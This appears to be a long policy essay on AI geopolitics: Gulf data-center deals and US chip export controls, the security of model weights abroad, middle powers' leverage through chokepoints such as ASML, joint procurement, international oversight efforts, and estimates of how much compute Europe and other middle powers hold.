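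Under the original plan, G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, and OpenAI keeps its models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. G42's chief, Xiao, also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

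In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. Xiao went further in Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*, promising that G42 would match everything it builds in the UAE "exactly in the United States". *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since made new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors, and that funds in the region are discussing taking part in a $20–30 billion financing round.

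### Microsoft

Microsoft has been in the UAE longer and controls more of what it uses there. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on the company's board. In November 2025, Microsoft said its spending in the country would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, including the G42 investment. It also announced 200 megawatts of new capacity with Khazna, G42's data center company, due before the end of 2026.

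Microsoft said then that it already had computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, fewer than the trillion-weight model described earlier would need for its hundred-day training run. Microsoft uses the chips to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for its cloud customers. It controls the chips and the customers' accounts, even where Khazna owns the building.

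In September 2026 Microsoft promised to spend at least $10 billion across the Gulf by 2030 to strengthen the region's "digital resilience", according to Warner's *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (2026). That sum includes running costs and covers Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026), so it shouldn't simply be added to the $15.2 billion.

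### Humain

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has larger plans than G42 but seems to be further behind. Its main owners are the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and the oil company Aramco. In September 2026 a contractor won the infrastructure work for a six-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that the same month, Humain and its partner DataVolt had only just begun building the first 100 megawatts of another campus, at Oxagon on the Red Sea. In October, Humain was still looking for a builder for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh.

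The US government cleared Humain for 35,000 GB300-class chips in November 2025, the same number as G42. Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia would add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), with the first installations due in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an American customer that Humain hasn't named. The cloud company Nebius will be the first customer at the Red Sea campus. Humain has its own Arabic model, ALLaM, but most of this looks like renting data center capacity to companies that bring their own models.

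Humain's November loans would pay for only a small fraction of the GPUs that its grid connections could eventually power. It borrowed up to $293 million for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually carry a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the same price per megawatt, GPUs for the full gigawatt would cost nearly $12 billion, and GPUs for six gigawatts would cost about $70 billion.

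Saudi Arabia has promised to invest nearly $1 trillion in the United States, but that pledge covers much more than AI and doesn't commit the country to matching each Saudi data center with an American one.

### How Washington controls the chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia face different US export rules. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a favoured group that otherwise consists of NATO countries and other allies. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) notes that the UAE is the only country in the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate limits on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia isn't in the group, and companies still need licences to send it advanced chips.

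The UAE's promotion opened only part of its market. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives licence-free access to the Emirati government, including its armed forces, and to eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify automatically. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access to chips until April 6, 2027, and must apply again if they haven't become American companies by then.

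Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that an exporter has to check that the final recipient and every end user, not just the buyer, are on the approved list. Approval doesn't override separate American limits on what people may use the chips for.

A Chinese company could avoid all this by renting computing time over the internet, since it would never receive a chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department partly closed that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries. Because the requirement limits how the chips are used, it presumably applies to G42 as well.

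G42 has also accepted more intrusive controls. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested in 2024, and the investment agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. By February 2026, G42 was building a monitoring system to let American officials check who was using its clusters. Jacob Helberg, the official who runs Pax Silica, told Congress that the system was unprecedented and might spread to other members.

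None of this has earned G42 permanent access. TNW reports that its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, with a new company in the United States as another option. That would satisfy the July rule, but the UAE would have given up control of its national champion to get it chips. The short approval gives Washington strong leverage over G42 while the campus is being built, but it is a poor basis for a project that will take years, because lenders can't know whether the later buildings will ever contain chips.

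### What protects the weights

A data center in Abu Dhabi that serves OpenAI's best model must hold a full copy of the model's weights, even if it is not used for training. The controls differ in how much they protect that copy.

| Control | What it limits | Effect on theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and the approved list | Where chips go and who may use them | None directly |
| Remote-access rule | Renting computing power to Chinese companies | None directly |
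| Monitoring of G42's clusters | Forbidden users | Might expose an intruder, but could miss a quiet copy |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | One possible route for spying | Some protection |
| American operator | Who can log in to the servers | The most, if only its staff hold the encryption keys |

G42 also runs its chips under a security framework called the Regulated Technology Environment, which the Commerce Department approved. This should help keep the hardware and its users within American rules. Protecting model weights from the data center's owner is harder. An operator can encrypt the weights on disk and decrypt them only inside the chip, which would stop an ordinary thief, but a government could keep the machines for months and bring in specialists to attack them.

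OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping its newest models in the United States and sending only older ones to the Gulf. The UAE would then get AI that lags behind what Americans use, so the two countries wouldn't advance at the same pace.

The chips at the UAE campus can train models as well as run them, though most descriptions emphasise running them. MEA Tech Watch refers to fast responses for users in the region and beyond, and G42 has promoted Abu Dhabi as a place from which to reach billions of people. A cluster that answers customers' questions during the day could train models at night, or run AI agents that do research. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, as in Shulman's argument, a site that never trains a frontier model could still contribute a lot to the next one.

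### The Iran war

The US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 made physical security, until then a theoretical worry, the most urgent one. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

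In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map purportedly showing its location. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Officials responded by rethinking the campus. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead at a single site with extra protection, and the other four to be spread across the country. Some buildings may be underground, and officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably also blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

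Spreading the chips out makes sense if the campus mainly runs models, because each site can serve its own users and one missile can't shut them all down. But it makes the campus less useful for a single large training run, which works best with the chips close together. The war may therefore have pushed the UAE, apparently without anyone planning it, further towards hosting models that others have trained.

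The war also helped the UAE get chips. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's "key role" in supporting the American campaign when it relaxed the chip export rules in July. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward. The change came within months of Iran showing that it could hit data centers in the Gulf.

### Are the deals a good idea?

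American supporters of Gulf data centers point first to electricity, because AI companies need gigawatts quickly and new power plants and grid connections in the United States can take years. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, praised partners that can deliver power on that scale and use it to run American technology, according to AAP's *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*.

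The UAE's power supply is also limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus would need electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. If G42 keeps its promise to match every building there with one in the United States, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will need another on the American grid. The promise is a good answer to people who fear that investment will leave the United States, but it weakens the claim that building in the Gulf avoids American power shortages.

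Whether the deals leave the United States with less computing power depends on whether chips or electricity are in short supply. If American companies have more chips than they can power, sending some to Abu Dhabi puts them to use sooner. But if chips are the shortage, every chip sent to the Gulf is one fewer for American data centers. The Commerce Department says its July rule won't compromise construction at home, but the rule doesn't give American buyers priority. When chips go to an American company's own site abroad, the company can still use them, so the move affects where the country's computing power is located more than how much it has.

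The strategic case for selling American chips to Gulf countries is that they will build AI with some country's technology, and it is better for the United States if that technology isn't Chinese. G42 removed its Chinese equipment in exchange for American access, but it is less clear what further changes that access can secure. Huawei can't easily supply hundreds of thousands of chips as good as Nvidia's, so a Gulf threat to switch suppliers is less convincing than it sounds. But refusing to sell any chips would give these governments a strong reason to help China catch up, with money and energy that China could use.

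Critics worry most about chips or computing power reaching China. Stealing chips from a large cluster would be difficult because they sit in heavy racks, inspectors can count them, and an American operator would notice when they stopped responding. A reseller with a few hundred chips in a warehouse is a much easier source. Remote access and hidden ownership are harder to police, so the monitoring system and the November rule matter more than further chip counts. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had severed its ties with China.

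Some of the distrust is about how the deals came about. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and asked the commerce secretary to testify about it. The rule provides favourable treatment for applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investor that had made a $2 billion investment using a cryptocurrency issued by a Trump family company. Democrats also pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of that family business shortly before Trump returned to office. Helberg rejected any connection, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct, but the appearance of a conflict of interest makes it harder to trust officials' assurances about the safeguards.

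The host countries, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, are monarchies whose citizens can't vote their rulers out. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei included non-democratic countries with large data centers among the actors who might misuse powerful AI. He worried that such a government could seize the data centers and use the AI inside them, though he considered this a smaller danger than the one posed by a country like China, which develops its own frontier models.

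A government could use AI for repression without seizing anything. If it works through OpenAI's or Microsoft's service, the company can at least refuse certain uses and close the account. The July rule also lets Emirati agencies and armed forces import chips for themselves. They could run a model with published weights on those chips, and no American company would be able to refuse any use. That exemption is probably a greater surveillance concern than Stargate UAE.

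### What a host could do with a finished campus

Suppose that the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE is complete and that Washington and Abu Dhabi fall out. Humain's figure of 84 megawatts for 27,000 GPUs implies about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a gigawatt would supply roughly 320,000 GPUs. If each does the work of 2.5 H100s, which is about right for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the cluster would have the computing power of about 800,000 H100s.

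At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts would power about 65,000 GPUs. G42's licence covers that many if the 35,000 systems are GB300 units with two GPUs each. If they are single GPUs, the licence covers only about half of the first stage.

OpenAI said it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as a year before. If that has tripled again, it now has about 6 gigawatts. A finished Stargate UAE would be about a sixth of that, and the first 200 megawatts about 3%. If the cluster takes until the end of 2027 and OpenAI's capacity keeps tripling each year, the finished cluster would be about 6% of the total. The whole five-gigawatt campus would have nearly as much capacity as OpenAI has today by this estimate, but several companies would share it, and it will take years to build.

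The UAE's simplest option as host would be to cut the power. OpenAI would lose between a twentieth and a sixth of its computing capacity, and customers in the region would get slower service or none, but OpenAI could move its most important work elsewhere. The UAE would lose its own access to the models, its income from the site and probably any chance of buying more American chips.

Seizing the site would give the UAE much more. At the chip speed used earlier, the cluster could repeat the trillion-weight training run in less than five days. In a hundred days it could perform almost 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is more than MacAskill's coalition would allow without permission. But the UAE would need engineers who know how to train a frontier model, and it would have to keep the cluster running without Nvidia's software updates or spare parts.

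With a copy of OpenAI's weights, the UAE would not need to train a model. About ten of these GPUs have enough memory to run the earlier two-terabyte model, so the cluster could run around 32,000 copies, each serving many users or working on research. OpenAI could prevent this by erasing the weights or destroying the encryption keys if it had some warning and was still connected to the site. Otherwise, the UAE would have a frontier model for a few months, until newer ones overtook it.

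The UAE depends on the United States for weapons and protection, and the war with Iran has made that dependence more obvious. A seizure is therefore hard to imagine now. The United States has the most leverage before the chips arrive, when it can still refuse a shipment or let G42's approval lapse in April.

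## Bargaining for access instead of building a model

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Middle powers without their own frontier models need dependable access to American ones to do this.

A company's promise of access isn't worth much without its government's consent. In 2026 Anthropic extended Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the order that shut down Fable 5 also cut off foreign access to Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks (Casteels, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give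 Europe Strategic Control*, 2026).

### Four possible futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), argues that the right strategy depends on how quickly frontier models improve and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. These two variables give four scenarios.

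| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can easily copy. The leading laboratories have learned to protect their methods and to stop rivals from training weaker models on their outputs. The United States has both the means and the motive to keep the best models for itself, so a middle power's best option may be to control something the American AI industry can't do without. Ordinary trade won't be enough protection because, as Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, it works while AI is mainly a civilian technology, but not once governments treat AI as a security asset.

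If the premium is large but progress is slow, countries have time to negotiate a better access tier, for instance by hosting data centers. A joint model also makes the most sense in this case, because the frontier advances less during the three years a project might need to catch up.

If the best models are only slightly better than open ones, a cut-off does much less damage, because a country can switch to an open model. Success then depends on how well its companies and public services use AI. They can learn from others' mistakes if progress is slow, but a country that takes years to reorganise will fall behind if progress is fast. Whatever the pace, no bloc has much of a lead to share, since outsiders can get almost the same models.

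Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Even if open models are excellent, countries still need chips to run them, so a company that supplies the chip industry will keep earning money. But a national frontier model could be nearly worthless if a free one matches it.

### How a chokepoint works

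A chokepoint is a supply that has few substitutes, is hard for new competitors to make, and is hard for engineers to design around. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* considers the Dutch company ASML about as good an example as a middle power could have. ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits with light, and builds about 70 a year. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce the light, and mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make direct the light onto the silicon. Canon has spent years on a method that stamps the pattern instead, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

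If the Dutch government stopped ASML's sales only to factories in the United States, American AI companies would lose little at first, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mainly in Taiwan. To put real pressure on Washington, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC, ASML's largest customer. That would hurt Taiwan and everyone who buys advanced chips, including Europeans.

It would also be slow, because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already had. A new machine takes months to install, and a wafer then spends about three months in production, so AI companies might notice little effect for most of a year.

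After that the shortage could grow quickly. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power triples each year, as OpenAI's capacity roughly did in 2025. A stock of 1 grows to 3 in the first year and would normally reach 9 in the second. If chip output stays at its first-year level, the stock reaches only 5, or 44% less. The real shortfall would probably be smaller, because factories could make fewer phone chips and designers could get more from each wafer.

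Stopping maintenance would hurt sooner. ASML stations engineers alongside its machines who learn some repairs only through experience. Output would fall as machines broke down, perhaps within months. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from AI before then might accept the damage.

The Netherlands would suffer too. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If Washington blocked the light sources, ASML couldn't build EUV machines for anyone. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Losing a year of those orders would cost about €900 for every person in the Netherlands, before counting ASML's own losses or any American retaliation in finance or defence.

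Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, wants Europe to offer continued supply and servicing of ASML's machines in return for guaranteed access to the best American models and chips. But the Dutch government might not have the legal power to bargain this way. Boekestijn concedes that Dutch export law provides no basis for commercial retaliation. The EU has a law against economic coercion, but he thinks a refusal to supply AI models doesn't meet its definition.

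### Why one country isn't enough

Several countries could share the cost. The same €16 billion spread across the whole EU is about €36 a person, so other members could afford to compensate the Netherlands. Without a promise of compensation, the Dutch would take nearly all the risk to win access that every other ally would also get.

A group can also combine threats that work at different speeds. Every new AI chip needs fast memory, so a halt to South Korean shipments would hurt as soon as stocks ran out, while a halt to lithography sales would do more damage later. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* cites a proposal by Judith Dada to pool memory and lithography with Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Each source of leverage is fragile alone, but Dada expects the combination, which no coalition has tried,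 to be strong enough to bargain for frontier access.

Europe's division of powers makes even a European coalition difficult. As Casteels points out, the Netherlands controls its own exports, so the United States can deal with the Dutch government alone. A threat to restrict both ASML's machines and access to the European market would need the Dutch government and the EU institutions to agree, probably during a crisis in which the United States was offering some member states a better deal.

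Washington may also object to the coalition itself. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says that countries in Pax Silica can't also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent group of allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

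### Buying together

Brookings proposes a less confrontational approach, in which middle powers use their public budgets to create a shared market. Governments would make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy AI systems from one another's companies. A company with guaranteed orders from hospitals in several countries could borrow against those orders, and the hospitals would give it the operating data it needed to improve its systems. The commitments have to be binding because each government would otherwise be tempted to buy the cheapest system and leave the others to support the new suppliers.

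The plan concentrates on robots and industrial systems, where American companies are less dominant than they are in chatbots. China is already a formidable competitor there and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings wants the coalition to avoid competing on price. The coalition would focus on power grids, railways, ports and hospitals, whose operators may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is. Members would share some large training runs but adapt existing American or Chinese models where that was safe and cheaper.

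This isn't a cheap alternative to building a frontier model. Brookings expects the programme to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, comparable to Leicht's $500 billion moonshot, and says the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The programme also wouldn't end the dependence on American chips. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Joint stockpiles of chips and open models kept in reserve would let members continue their most important work during a cut-off, making the threat of one less frightening.

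Forethought suggests that middle powers could win over the AI companies themselves by hosting their data centers in return for guaranteed access, investing in them, and becoming such large customers that losing them would be expensive. Washington lifted the June restrictions after negotiating with Anthropic, which is a little evidence for this approach. But a company can't overrule its government, and a cut-off would do more harm to a country that uses the company's AI heavily.

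In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) thinks that linking European industry to American laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence. This seems right about concessions Europe can't take back. A factory that lets an American company train on its production data can't later remove what the model has learned. Annual contracts and electricity supplies are safer to trade, because a government can threaten not to renew them.

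### Bargaining over oversight

Middle powers have also begun to bargain over how companies test AI, which affects these countries whether or not they can buy the models. On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement on controlling frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories.

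They want companies to test every frontier model before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expert advice. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance, and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

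The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India didn't sign, and the United States and China have authority over nearly all frontier developers. The signatories also didn't tie their demands to anything they could withhold, though they have some power to act alone. The EU could make outside testing a condition of selling a model in its market, but a company might respond by releasing the model there later or not at all.

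The UK is trying to reach the countries that stayed out. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. All six of the absent countries belong to the G20, so the Compact could include the governments that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them could insist on weaker terms. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so for now Britain has no such law to offer as a model.

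The London think tank Chatham House has encouraged Britain to take on this kind of role. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Britain's security expertise and close ties to Washington should make it a good go-between, but those ties also give it more to lose if the group ever has to threaten the United States.

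### Would the leverage work in a crisis?

Nobody has yet used a chokepoint to win access to a frontier model, so the leverage may not exist when countries need it. Dylan looked for evidence in an earlier dispute, when the United States pressed the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024 to restrict sales to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than EUV. If ASML gives the Dutch any power over Washington, that power should have shown in these talks.

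The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, and a senior official called this a "down payment" towards allied cooperation. The Dutch waited until June 2023 to announce controls, then licensed further shipments until January 2024. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

The former officials Dylan interviewed gave a different account. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences after American complaints. Washington could have extended its own controls to ASML's machines from the start. Some officials worried that this would lead foreign companies to redesign their products to avoid American parts, but most held back because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

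This is good evidence that a chokepoint doesn't protect a country automatically. Brookings would prefer that middle powers never use their supplies to apply pressure and instead rely on mutual dependence to encourage restraint, but in this case the Americans barely considered the danger. Dylan concludes that a country needs a supply the leading power can't replace, less to lose from a cut-off than that power has, and the ability to survive retaliation for long enough. On its own, the Netherlands probably meets only the first condition.

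The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If they didn't, the United States would extend its rules to any machine with even one American component. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reported that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June while lobbying against the bill. According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the bill looked set by mid-November to become part of the annual defence bill, after revelations about chip smuggling.

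The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Its trade minister is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and they may consider countermeasures, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and Reiners expects it to retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stops servicing Chinese machines, so the Dutch could face punishment from either China or the United States.

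Supporters of chokepoints can reply that the earlier talks never tested a threat, because the Dutch didn't make one. The Netherlands was defending ASML's export sales, and it might take greater risks for something worth much more, such as access to the technology its whole economy may come to depend on. The Dutch were also bargaining largely alone, while the proposal is for several suppliers to act together.

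Leverage could also be useful even if it were too weak to win a confrontation. The prospect of modest losses might lead Washington to consult its allies before another shutdown like that of Fable 5, or to exempt their hospitals and power grids. It probably wouldn't be enough in Chokepoint World, where the United States might think its best models were worth almost any disruption to trade. Allies could test their bargaining power now by offering a guaranteed supply of chipmaking equipment in return for a written promise of notice before the next shutdown and exemptions from it.

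## Can pooled computing power and talent reach the frontier?

Abecassis and colleagues claim that middle powers together have, or will soon have, enough chips and researchers to train a frontier model, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well, though it is much weaker on whether these countries could stay at the frontier for long.

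### How much compute the middle powers have

The Blueprint's numbers come from a database of large chip clusters maintained by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. In October 2025 the database listed the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, or about 7% of the US total.

All three numbers are far too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100 equivalents by the end of September 2025, more than eleven times the Blueprint's combined total. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, more than the database showed for the whole United States. China's clusters are especially hard to find, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's Chinese figures as lower bounds. The comparison also leaves out possible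 partners such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands.

Epoch AI now tracks chips through customs records. By that method, its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, including the Gulf states. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

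Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, so Europe's share would be about 2.2 million. If a joint project used every AI chip in Europe, it would have slightly more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

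*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Chips in Europe may also belong to American companies, five of which owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Even the Blueprint's 79,000 H100s could complete a single training run the size of the earlier trillion-weight example in about six weeks. But a run ten times larger would take them more than fourteen months, and the resulting model would be out of date by then.

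### One run and a whole research program

The Blueprint's cost projection starts from Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch estimated that Grok 4 cost $480 million to train, including electricity and the share of the hardware's lifetime that the run used up, but not salaries. The cost of the leading training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the cost of the leading cluster by a factor of 1.9.

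| Year | Leading run | Leading cluster | A year's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.48 billion | $3 billion | $2–5 billion |
| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $5.7 billion | $5–12 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $12–28 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $29–66 billion |

The last column, which isn't in the Blueprint, is based on a 2026 paper by Denain and Wu. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the cost of companies' final runs with their total spending on research compute. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Final runs took about 10% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. If one leading run a year takes between 10% and 23% of a project's research compute, that compute would cost roughly $46–106 billion for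 2026 to 2028.

A follower might hope to pay only the lower figure, since it can see what worked for the leaders and skip their failed experiments. MiniMax's 23% fits that idea, but Z.ai's 12% doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic also says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models, which may have helped MiniMax in a way that a group of democratic governments could hardly copy.

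The projected cost of a single training run is hard to check because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, which means the record roughly doubled each year. That puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, below the $1.15 billion projected for 2026, though a developer may have spent more than a billion dollars on a run without outsiders knowing. Amodei, whom the Blueprint cites, had expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026.

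Companies' total spending is better documented and much higher. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than forty times the projected cost of the year's leading training run. Much of that money goes to serving customers, which a joint project could mostly avoid at first. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter.

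But Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its operating loss was $567 million, so customers covered about 97% of its costs. Governments could fund the first few years of a joint project if they really wanted it, but the project would have to keep asking them for more money, while its competitors would get most of theirs from customers.

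### The gigafactories are late

The Blueprint relies on the EU having five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. In June 2025, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By December, the Texas site was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Commission didn't open its call for tenders until July 30, 2026.

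The call now allows up to seven gigafactories, in two groups:

- Up to four projects can each get as much as €100 million from the EU in the first phase, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.
- Up to three others can each get €200 million and then a further €800 million, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

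EU and national funding for AI gigafactories could reach €10 billion, and the organisers expect at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). By comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

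Tenders for the three better-funded projects were due on December 3, 2026. The deadline for the other four is February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

EuroHPC JU requires each site to have at least three to four times as many top-end processors as Europe's most powerful public AI centers. If the benchmark is Germany's JUPITER, which has 24,000 GPUs, four times as many is 96,000. Seven sites of that size, with chips each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, would have about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

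The sites will open much later than that. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, awards are expected by early 2027 and construction is expected to begin the same year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 42 months to go from approval to running chips in Germany, 34 in the United Kingdom and 24 in the United States. A German gigafactory approved in early 2027 would therefore open in the second half of 2030, and even at American speed it wouldn't open until 2029.

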